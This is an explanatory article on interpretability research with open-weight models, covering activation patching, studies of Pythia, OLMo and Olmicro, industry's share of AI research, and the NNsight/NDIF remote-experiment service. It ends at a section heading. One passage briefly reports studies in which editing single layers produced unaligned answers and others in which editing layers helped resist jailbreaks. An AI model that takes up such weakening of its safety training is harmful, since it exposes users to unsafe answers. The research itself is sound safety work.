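# Interpretability research on open-weight models by universities and independent researchers

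## Why interpretability needs model weights, and what industry concentration means

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for each word that might come next. What each layer does depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts until the predictions are good. Because engineers don't set these numbers by hand, they can't simply look up why a model gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out the reason from the weights and the numbers the model computes along the way. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the particular parts and steps behind a behaviour.

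Interpretability research requires access to a model's internals. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can examine any model they have built. Academic, nonprofit and independent researchers mostly cannot afford to train comparable models, so they depend on weights that others release. Many companies and a few nonprofits now release them, which has made interpretability look like a possible exception within machine learning, a field where outsiders gain ground while the rest of the discipline moves into companies. Whether it is an exception depends on the measure, because more papers, a larger share of papers, more influence and less dependence on companies do not necessarily occur together.

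### Reading activations and changing them

Suppose a model puts most of its probability on "Paris" when given "The capital of France is", and on "Rome" when given "The capital of Italy is". A researcher wants to know where inside the model the country's name starts to determine the city's name.

At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word of the input. The list often contains several thousand numbers. The researcher can begin by saving the activations at one layer for many sentences about France and many about Italy, and training a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds, information about the country is present at that layer. This does not show that the model uses the information, because later layers might ignore it and get the answer from somewhere else.

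So the researcher intervenes. They run the model on the French sentence and store the activations at one layer and one word. Then they run it on the Italian sentence, stop at the same layer and word, overwrite the model's own numbers with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output moves from "Rome" to "Paris", the later layers must be drawing on something in those numbers. The comparison can be made exact. Let D be the log-probability of "Paris" minus the log-probability of "Rome". The effect of the swap is then

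(D after the swap − D for Italy) / (D for France − D for Italy),

which is 0 if the swap changed nothing and 1 if it turned the Italian case fully into the French one. Repeating this for each layer and word gives a map. The map might show, for instance, that the swap works at the country's name in the early layers and at the last word in the late ones, which would suggest that some layer in between carries the information across. A careful researcher also runs controls. Activations from a sentence about Japan ought to produce "Tokyo", and if they produce "Paris" the explanation is wrong.

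A map of this kind gives a location but not the meaning of the numbers there. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned components, are one attempt to interpret those numbers.

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several projects in which researchers examined or changed a model's internals. One team visualised and manipulated a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier words, to see how it learns a task from examples in the prompt. Another altered single layers, compared the model's responses to unethical requests before and after, and found that even minor edits to a specific layer could lead to unaligned answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance. Researchers in Singapore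 identified a few layers in Llama-2 and Mistral models that were critical to safe behaviour. Editing those layers made the models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety training) without worsening their answers to harmless prompts.

In all of these cases, someone had access to the model's intermediate computation. A person who can only send in a sentence and receive an answer could establish that the model can name capitals, and perhaps that it mixes some of them up, but could not read or overwrite the steps in between.

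### Open-weight, fully open and closed models

What a researcher can examine inside a model depends on what its developer has released. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, gives the usual division. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. Fully open models, which Lambert calls open source, also come with their training data and code. Examples include EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Closed models such as Claude are available only through an API, which lets a customer's program send text to the company's servers and get text back.

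Lambert puts Nvidia's Nemotron models between the first two groups because Nvidia releases much but not all of their training data. A single company can also have both open and closed models. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025.

An open-weight model is enough for the France and Italy experiment. Researchers also need the training data if they want to find out where a behaviour came from, for example which documents taught the model that Paris is a capital. None of the open models that Miller and colleagues examined came with its pretraining data, and they think this probably affected what kinds of research people did with the models, especially research on model internals.

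An ordinary commercial interface gives researchers almost none of the access the experiment requires. Miller and colleagues took OpenAI's API as their standard case. A customer could send prompts, upload a file of up to 512 megabytes for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), set a few options, and see three figures: the loss on the training data, the loss on held-out data, and the accuracy on training tokens. The customer could not see the weights, the activations, or what the fine-tuning had changed. Closed access also hinders research that doesn't need a model's internals. When a company retires an old version of a model, nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. Researchers who tested ChatGPT's mathematical abilities through its web page could not find out exactly which version they were testing or adjust the randomness of its answers.

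A company could build an API that returned activations and accepted edits to them. But Miller and colleagues point out that companies have reasons not to, because the more an interface exposes, the more a competitor can learn from it.

### What researchers use weights for

CSET's study is also the best available count of how much research depends on weights. Miller and colleagues picked eight families of open models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Llama-3 in 2024, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers that mention each family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (242 without duplicates). For comparison, they reviewed 203 papers that mention closed models, of which 137 used one. They sorted the researchers' uses of the models into eight kinds.

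| Use | What it involves | Does it need weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training for a task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Analysing weights, activations or architecture | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or cheaper to run | Always | 27% |
| Modification | Other changes, such as handling longer texts | Always | 16% |
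| Continued pretraining | Extending general knowledge with large datasets | Always | 8% |
| Combination | Merging models, or joining text with images | Always | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different chips | Always | 1% |
| Prompting | Sending inputs and studying outputs | No | Not counted |

A paper can appear in several rows. "Mostly" means that some closed APIs allow a limited version of the same thing. Interpretability falls largely under examination, which accounts for about 70 of the 258 papers (27%).

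The papers on closed models showed much less variety. All 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 prompted them. In the other eight, researchers fine-tuned a closed model, and Miller and colleagues included these only because they searched specifically for such cases. They also excluded papers that only prompted an open model, which explains some of the contrast and means the table cannot show how common such papers are. This exclusion does not affect the finding that matters for interpretability, which is that researchers who had only a closed model did almost nothing with it except prompt it.

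Nearly 90% of the papers in the study that needed weights had an author at an academic institution, about 50% had an author at a company, and about 35% had both. A little over half therefore had academic authors but none from a company, and roughly 15% had company authors but none from academia. Miller and colleagues warn against concluding that open weights have shifted this kind of research to academics, who probably dominate the sample because they are more likely to publish. A company engineer who examines Llama's activations to fix a product has no need to write a paper. The figures also cover all seven uses that involve weights, of which fine-tuning is the most common, so they are at best indirect evidence about interpretability.

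### The move of machine learning into companies

In the standard reference on the general trend, a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that companies increasingly dominate the three ingredients of modern AI research. MIT IDE's announcement of the article, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, lists these as computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020.

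Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson worried in particular that academics with neither access to company systems nor the money to build rival ones would have little ability to interpret the systems that mattered. In *Study*, an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood quotes Thompson on the resources needed to audit a company's model for fairness, since one way to do it is to create a different model for comparison. Open weights weaken this argument a good deal, because a group that downloads a model doesn't have to pay to train it. Most of the models in CSET's sample have between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough for a single graphics processor or a small cluster. But such a group can still study only what some company chose to release.

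Industry's dominance in producing models has changed little since 2021. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 91.6%. Five came from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other organisations and one from academia. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models by hand, and the earlier 96% covered only the largest models, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, the most common form of release, and published no training code for 80.

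The upward trend in papers that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described seems to have stopped at about the point where their data ended. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found a rise, with the share of joint papers flat from 2010 to 2017 and then growing until 2020 or 2021, depending on the conference. For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. They found that the share of empirical papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen notably since, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. The smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer papers, because the conferences grew from 6,616 papers in 2021 to 12,026 in 2024. Companies may not be doing less research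 either, since Coakley and colleagues suggest that they may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products.

Other measures disagree with one another. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) measures funding instead of affiliation and finds that the industry share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, but cautions that this does not necessarily imply a smaller industry presence. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) finds that the proportion of papers with industry collaboration trended upward in most of five subfields and rose rapidly in computer vision between 2020 and 2024. An average for the whole discipline can hide subfields that move in the opposite direction, which is one reason to measure interpretability separately.

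Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) cover the most recent years in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. They collected papers from the AI section of arXiv, a server where researchers post work before formal publication, and used a language model to label each one academic, industry or mixed. The affiliations for roughly a third of the papers remained unknown, so they checked 50 of these by hand for each year and divided up the rest in the same proportions. After this adjustment, 36% of papers had at least one industry author in both 2021 and 2025. If the unknown papers are left out, the share fell from 38% to 35%. Neither comparison reliably shows a trend, since 50 hand-checked papers a year leave an uncertainty of several percentage points in the adjusted shares. The average number of authors per paper also grew from 4.4 to 5.5, which makes each paper more likely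 to include someone from a company. The share of authors who work in industry could therefore have fallen slightly even if the share of papers with an industry author stayed flat.

The safest reading is that companies' share of published papers rose until about 2020 and has since stayed flat or fallen, and that companies control nearly all of the models. About half of CSET's weight-dependent papers had a company author, compared with 36% in the arXiv sample. The samples differ, and CSET's selection by citations probably favours companies, because papers with Big Tech funding are cited more. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that research on open weights is unusually free of industry involvement.

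### What a counter-trend would require

Interpretability would be a counter-trend only if outside researchers, meaning those at universities and nonprofits or working independently, produced a growing share of its research. A growing number of outside papers isn't enough to show this. In Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures, papers with only academic authors rose from 8,056 in 2021 to 28,541 in 2025, but their share of all papers fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.7%, because the whole field grew, including research by companies.

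The fraction also has to come from one set of papers, with one rule for crediting joint work, because the same 2025 data put the academic share at 64% if joint papers count as industry and 91% if they count as academic. It also has to be compared with machine learning as a whole. If industry's share of all machine learning papers has been declining since about 2020, some rise in the outside share of interpretability research would be expected anyway, and would make the field typical. To count as a counter-trend, the outside share of interpretability research would have to rise over several years, and faster than the outside share of machine learning as a whole.

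## Pythia and the open models that followed it

In 2023 EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective on the chat service Discord, released 16 language models that outside researchers could study. The models, presented in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), were intended for research on how a model develops during training and how it changes with size. The team put consistency ahead of performance. For example, every model has the same basic design, including an arrangement of layers that engineers generally advise against for models with fewer than 6 billion weights. To the team's surprise, the models still did about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size.

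The team included people from universities and several companies. The models were built for open science, but they depended on a company, Stability AI, for computing power, which was the most expensive part of building them.

### Sizes, data order and checkpoints

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Each training run covered about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 143,000 steps. Models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same text in the same order.

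The team saved 154 checkpoints during each run: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. By their count, some models in the GPT-Neo suite had only 30 checkpoints, some in BLOOM had eight, and some in OPT had two. They also published a tool that reconstructs the text used in every training step.

The shared data makes comparisons between sizes easier to interpret. If one developer's model can do something that another developer's smaller model cannot, the reason could be its size, its training text or the order of that text. When two Pythia models differ in this way, size is the main remaining explanation, although a few settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), also vary with size.

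A finished model may contain a component that seems to explain an ability, but only earlier checkpoints can show whether the component appeared before the ability did. If both appear between steps 3,000 and 4,000, a researcher can read the 2.1 billion tokens of text used in those steps. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with altered text and compare the result with the original run. The deduplicated version of the Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so training goes through it about one and a half times, and researchers can study the effect of repeated text by comparing checkpoints from before and after the second pass begins.

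### The original case studies

Biderman and colleagues tried out these possibilities in three experiments. In the gender bias experiment, they took deduplicated models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and went back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens (7%) before the end of training. They then reran the rest of training on the same text in the same order, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-weight model, they also did this from a checkpoint 63 billion tokens (21%) before the end.

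They measured the effect with WinoBias, a benchmark that records how often a model gives the higher probability to the pronoun that fits an occupational stereotype. Every retrained model did so less often, and the largest moved from a stereotyped bias to the opposite one. Bias also fell on another benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, but those scores fluctuated so much during training that the team could not tell whether the models or the benchmark was unreliable. Because only the pronouns differed, they could attribute the change in bias to the pronouns, which they could not have done by comparing two models trained on different collections of text.

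The memorisation experiment tested a hunch. Several of the researchers expected models to memorise late text more than early text, because later training has less time to blend it into more general representations. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. They applied this test to the opening of every sequence in the training data, in training order, and counted the memorised sequences in each group of 512. If memorised sequences occur at a constant average rate of λ per group, the probability of finding k of them in a group is

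P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. If the rate drifted during training, too many groups would have very low or very high counts. The counts for the 12-billion model fitted the Poisson distribution extremely well, so a text's position in training appears to have little influence on whether the model memorises it. A developer therefore can't protect private text by moving it to the beginning or end. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting sensitive text at the beginning anyway, because the developer can then notice memorisation before the run is over.

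The third experiment tested whether models answer questions more accurately when the relevant terms are more common in the training data. The team asked the models addition, multiplication and trivia questions, and counted how often the relevant numbers and names had appeared in the training text up to each checkpoint. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, accuracy was higher for more frequent terms only after step 65,000, about 45% of the way through training. Smaller models mostly never developed this pattern, but that result is hard to interpret because those with fewer than a billion weights did badly however common the terms were.

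### Following one mechanism through training

None of the three experiments examined activations. Researchers have since combined Pythia's checkpoints with interventions on the models' internals. The clearest example is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues at EleutherAI, the University of Amsterdam and Brown University. It examines whether an explanation of a finished model also holds for the same model earlier in training. Most mechanistic studies cover only one snapshot of a model, while companies often keep training the models they deploy.

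The researchers tracked a circuit, the smallest part of a model that can still do a task when they corrupt everything outside it. A circuit consists of attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. The researchers examined one of their four tasks most closely. In it, the model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The model's score is its output value for "Mary" minus its output value for "John". In a comparison prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John".

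They first measured this score throughout training to see when the ability appeared. Then, in models of up to 2.8 billion weights, they looked for the circuit at each checkpoint. For each connection between components, they estimated how much the output would change if that connection carried activations from the comparison prompt. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects and searched for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the full model's performance.

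The researchers then used tests from earlier research to find out what each head in the circuit did. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes. They appeared during or just before the rise in the score, which is good evidence that they produce the ability. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned the task soonest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it at about the same pace as the 160-million one.

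Individual attention heads were surprisingly unstable during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. On a date-completion task, the main head that raises the probability of the next number in a sequence lost this behaviour late in training, while a head in another layer took it on. Performance barely changed in either case. A researcher with only the finished model would not have known that different heads had performed these functions earlier.

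So Tigges and colleagues checked whether the procedure itself had changed. In the finished 160-million model they identified three stages. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this to direct the name movers away from it, and the name movers and a few helpers set the final scores. For each stage they calculated

importance = (effect of disabling the heads at that stage) / (effect of disabling every head that could have influenced the same point).

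Once the circuit had formed, the ratios generally stayed above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that set the final scores. They did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed roles, which indicates that the procedure stayed the same even as the components carrying it out changed. The ratios were also high in the larger models.

This is encouraging for outside researchers, who mostly work on small, finished models, but the evidence is narrow. The tasks had to be simple enough for small models to do, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. All the models also came from Pythia, so they share a design and training data, which could partly explain the similarity between sizes.

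In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used Pythia for its frequent early checkpoints, OLMo for its longer training, and BLOOM for its many languages. They trained crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but learn one dictionary of features for several checkpoints, which lets researchers follow a feature from one checkpoint to the next. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model make verbs agree with their subjects, and divided its absolute effect at one checkpoint by the sum of its absolute effects at all the checkpoints compared.

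In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a feature for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the end. Accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the features kept changing, from detectors of particular words towards more general grammatical categories. The effects are approximations, and people had to judge what each feature meant. The study is a good example of what open data and checkpoints allow with little computing power. Bayazit and colleagues trained the Pythia and OLMo crosscoders on samples of the models' own training text, and estimate that each crosscoder took 6 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

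Pythia is still in use. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) applies a separate sparse autoencoder to each of four layers in two Pythia models at seven checkpoints, for a total of 56. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) credits Pythia and OLMo with making systematic study of training possible, but says that most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static.

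### OLMo, from the first model to Olmicro

Pythia's main fully open successor is OLMo, from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. *OLMo* (2024) introduced the model along with its training data, training and evaluation code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, and described Pythia and BLOOM as the most open earlier releases. Ai2's *Language models* page lists the later OLMo 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The largest was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Pythia.

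Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It includes reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by one of the model's developers, calls the larger version the first fully open reasoning model of its size or larger. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement emphasises the "model flow", meaning every stage of development, and the ability to trace the model back to its training data. In March 2026 Ai2 (2026) announced Olmo Hybrid and released versions of the model from after pretraining, after further training on example answers, and after training on comparisons between answers. Researchers can use the newer OLMo models to study what happens inside a network when developers turn it into an assistant, whereas Pythia only lets them study pretraining.

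However, these models come in few sizes and are too large for many small groups to retrain. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, which follows Pythia's plan. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints and all the training data and code. It explains that Pythia needed a successor because its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. The Olmicro models can take in up to 64,000, and even the smallest answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. A university group with such access could therefore repeat the whole run with altered data, whereas Biderman and colleagues repeated only the last part of theirs.

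Olmicro does not replace Pythia in every respect. Its largest model is about 10 times the size of its smallest, compared with about 170 times for Pythia. Its models were also pretrained on different amounts of text, from 423 billion to 5.07 trillion tokens depending on size, so comparing the finished models mixes the effect of size with the effect of more text. Comparing checkpoints after equal amounts of text would reduce this problem. Only 20% of Olmicro's layers use full attention. The rest are recurrent layers, which carry a running summary forward through the text, and researchers can't apply the head-by-head analysis of Tigges and colleagues to them without adapting it.

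Ai2's independence also has limits. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia for open AI infrastructure. Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, Ai2's former chief executive, now leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Other former Ai2 researchers have joined him there. Researchers who use a fully open model don't depend on what a company chooses to disclose, but its developer still has to find funding for the next one and keep the people who can build it.

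### What researchers can't learn from weights alone

Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma come without their training data, so researchers can examine the finished networks but can answer few questions about how training shaped them.

| Question | What a researcher needs besides the finished weights |
|---|---|
| Which layers or heads carry the answer? | Nothing |
| When did they take on that role? | Checkpoints |
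| How much of its training text has the model memorised? | Training data |
| How often did a fact occur before the model could state it? | Checkpoints, and the data in order |
| Would different text have led to different behaviour? | Data, training code and a checkpoint to restart from |
| Does size alone explain a difference between two models? | Several sizes trained on the same data |

Researchers can partly get around some of these limits. If Llama is given the opening of a well-known book and continues it word for word, it has almost certainly memorised the passage. If it fails, the book may have been missing from the training data, or present but not memorised, so researchers can't calculate a rate of memorisation without knowing what the model trained on. They can also use a public collection of text to estimate how common a fact was in the training data, but nobody outside the company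 can measure the error. Where a developer publishes both a base model and its assistant version, researchers can compare the two but can't examine the stages of training in between.

Many researchers accept these limits because the models can do more. The Singapore team's search for layers critical to safe behaviour, for instance, needed models with safety training, which Pythia lacks. Llama, Gemma and Qwen also have published sparse autoencoders, which save newcomers much of the initial work. Olmo 3 has narrowed the gap in ability, but the strongest open-weight models come without their training data, and the strongest closed models are more capable still.

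### Which models researchers use

The most recent count of models in research papers covers AI as a whole, not just interpretability. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an automatically generated report, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers posted on arXiv between December 2022 and 24 August 2026. Llama appeared in 5,649 of them, about 2%. Its share rose from 0.07% in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.80% in the second, peaked at 2.66% in late 2024, and was 1.92% in the unfinished third quarter of 2026.

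Qwen rose from 0.10% in early 2024 to 1.52% in the second quarter of 2026, and was at 1.30% in the unfinished third quarter. DeepSeek, another Chinese family, rose from 0.21% in late 2024 to 1.89% in mid-2025, then settled near 1.1%. Gemma was at 0.88% and OLMo at 0.18% in the latest figures, while older families such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo had each fallen below 0.1%. Researchers have therefore spread out over more families, but nearly all the mentions in these figures are of models whose makers withhold their training data.

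Some of these papers mention Llama only to compare their own system with it, and a paper that names several models counts once for each. Keenable's search also misses papers that use a model without naming it in the abstract. It would have missed the circuit study by Tigges and colleagues, whose abstract does not contain the word "Pythia", and the crosscoder study by Bayazit and colleagues, whose abstract names none of its three model families. The undercount may well be worst for models like Pythia and OLMo, which researchers often choose in order to answer a general question. If these errors stay roughly constant over time, the rise of Qwen is more trustworthy than the exact gap between Llama and OLMo.

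Lambert's list of open-weight models that matter for research has four Llama releases between February 2023 and July 2024, and every later entry is a version of Qwen.

### Meta's releases and the move to Chinese models

Meta still releases weights, but not those of its best model. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model with a permissive licence. It can run on a computer with a single consumer graphics card, according to Davison's *Meta launches open AI model* (2026). On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which it describes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) presents the release as a change of direction. Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to Kitson's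 *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta says it can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. Interpretability research usually takes more memory than generating text, because researchers store activations and often work backwards through the network to see what affected the output. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9-billion and 12-billion Pythia models out of their circuit search because of the computation required. For a small university group, Muse Glimmer is the more realistic successor to Llama.

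The centre of open-weight development has moved to China. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, Chinese models make up none of the four entries for 2023, two of four for 2024, five of six for 2025, and all four for 2026 up to August. The timeline is one person's selection and omits the Muse models and Gemma, but the trend is clear enough.

Licences are not the main difficulty for researchers who rely on these models. Qwen and DeepSeek use permissive licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT respectively. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 only from companies that sell access to it and have more than $20 million in revenue, and Muse Spark Open has a similar condition. American developers have sometimes set stricter terms. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma allowed it to restrict use remotely, a condition it dropped with Gemma 4.

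The missing training data matters more. If a Qwen model refuses a question that a Llama model answers, researchers can compare activations and perhaps find the layer where the difference arises. But without the data, they can't check whether Alibaba's choice of text or its later training caused the difference. They also have no say in whether Alibaba, Moonshot or DeepSeek will publish the next model at a size they can afford to study.

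Researchers can keep using weights they have downloaded, whatever the company decides later, and Llama's continued lead in Keenable's count suggests that they stay with a familiar model family for years. One reason is the work involved in switching. A sparse autoencoder trained on Llama's activations does not work on Qwen's, and researchers who have mapped what each attention head does in one model must start again for the other. Each time the leading open models come from a different company, outside groups must either redo this work or continue with a model that fewer people use.

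## NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: shared access to large models

Anyone can download an open model's weights, but running the largest models takes several of the most expensive graphics processors. A team at Northeastern University in Boston has tried to solve this problem by giving researchers shared access to models. Researchers use the team's software library, NNsight, to write experiments on a model's internals. The team's service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), runs those experiments on a shared copy of the model and sends back the results.

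### How far research lagged behind the open models

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) measured the problem as well as describing their solution. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of interpretability research. They excluded works without experiments, such as surveys and tutorials, works from before 2019, and works that studied only closed models, custom-built models or models that aren't transformers (the design behind almost all current language models). That left 184 papers. For each paper, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25%.

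In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama, the model studied scored below 40%. Much stronger open models came out during this period, but few papers studied one that scored 70% or more. The median size of released open models was 2.7 times that of the models in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times in 2024.

The sample is not a random selection of the field because it comes from works cited in one survey, and the team had to estimate scores for some older models from others of similar size. A low score also doesn't show that a group wanted a better model and couldn't run it. Tigges and colleagues, for example, chose Pythia because they needed its checkpoints, and more computing power would not have given them checkpoints for Llama. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest only that engineering and infrastructure may explain part of the gap.

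The figures cover research up to early 2024, and there seems to be no newer count. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract about the team's tools, uses the same 184 papers to report a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly studied models and frontier systems. A new count would probably show a smaller gap, because Llama and Qwen are now the families that research abstracts mention most, and Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one good graphics card, scores in the high 60s. But the leading models all score near the top of MMLU, so a smaller gap would not mean that researchers had caught up with them, and model size is now a more useful comparison.

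The main obstacle to studying a large model is memory. The weights alone take up roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight,

and the usual format uses 2 bytes. Llama 3.1 8B therefore needs about 16 gigabytes. The 70B version needs about 140, or two high-end processors with 80 gigabytes each, which some university labs have. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte, so researchers have to spread it over several machines. They must then split the model into parts, keep the parts in step, and make their own experimental code work with the split version. A group can have the money for this and still lack the engineers.

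### From the researcher's code to the server and back

With NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment as a short block of code in PyTorch, the programming framework that most AI researchers already use. Writing the code requires only an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight records the instructions in the block instead of running them immediately. For example, if the code doubles the output of layer 5, NNsight records that operation and what it depends on. The complete record is called the intervention graph.

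At the end of the block, NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF, which puts it in a queue for the requested model. The model is already in the server's memory. When the request's turn comes, the server runs the model on the researcher's prompt. Each time the model reaches a point that the graph refers to, the server applies the researcher's operations to the activations there and puts any changed values back before the remaining layers run. It discards intermediate results as soon as no later operation needs them, and sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

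The arrangement has a simple formal description. Let the model's own computation be a graph C = (V, A, E), in which V is the set of values, A the set of operations, and E the connections between them. The researcher's edit is a second, much smaller graph C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of connections join them:

getters G ⊆ V × A′ and setters S ⊆ V′ × A.

A getter carries a value from the model into one of the researcher's operations, and a setter carries a result back into the model. The combined graph cannot contain a loop. A researcher can use the output of layer 5 to change layer 10, but can't do the reverse in a single run, because layer 10's output already depends on layer 5. The reverse takes two runs, one to save the value and another to insert it. NNsight can bundle several runs into one request, so the value can stay on the server.

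Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give an example that edits the MLP in layer 16 (counting from zero) of Llama 3.1 8B as the model processes the prompt "The truth is the". An MLP computes a long list of values, called neurons, and then combines them into its output. The researcher's code changes only three neurons, setting 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last word of the prompt. The later layers compute as usual from the altered output, and the model's next word changes from "truth" to "lie".

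The arithmetic of the edit is easy to follow. Each neuron i has a value hᵢ and a fixed list of weights wᵢ, and the MLP's output is the sum of all the products hᵢwᵢ. Setting three neurons to 10 therefore changes the output by

(10 − h₃₉₄)w₃₉₄ + (10 − h₅₄₉₀)w₅₄₉₀ + (10 − h₈₉₂₉)w₈₉₂₉,

which pushes the activations in a direction that depends only on those three neurons. The edit takes three lines in NNsight, compared with six in plain PyTorch, and one setting determines whether it runs on the researcher's own computer or on NDIF. As a finding about Llama, though, it is only a start. Someone who wanted to claim that these neurons reverse the meaning of a sentence would have to try many other prompts, and check that setting three random neurons to 10 does not have the same effect.

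Researchers can use the same method for most interpretability work, including swapping activations between two prompts, working backwards through the model to see what affected the output, and training a small classifier on the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code that trains a probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that few universities could load.

### Sharing one copy of a model

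Everyone studying the same model on NDIF shares one loaded copy. Edits last for only one run, and users can't alter the stored weights, so one person's experiment doesn't affect the next. The graph format helped make this sharing safe. By 2021, Anthropic had built an internal tool for remote experiments, Garçon, but it ran whatever code a researcher gave it, so sharing a model would have been unsafe and every user needed a separate copy. Outside researchers got a comparable tool about three years later, and it was cheaper to share.

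In 2024, NDIF handled requests one at a time, with a separate run of the model for each. The team planned to batch several users' prompts into a single run, with each experiment confined to its own rows of the activations. NDIF's *The Fabric* now describes researchers as sharing preloaded models simultaneously, which could mean either arrangement.

According to its documentation, NNsight now runs the researcher's code in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code needs a layer's output, it pauses until the model has computed it, and the model then pauses until the code has finished with that value. The current release, dated 23 November 2026 on NDIF's *nnsight* page, therefore lets researchers work with actual values inside the block. This should make it easier to find mistakes, which was hard with the graph. But the graph can no longer keep one user's code from harming another's,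 so the service presumably has to isolate users in some other way.

### Speed compared with a cluster and with Petals

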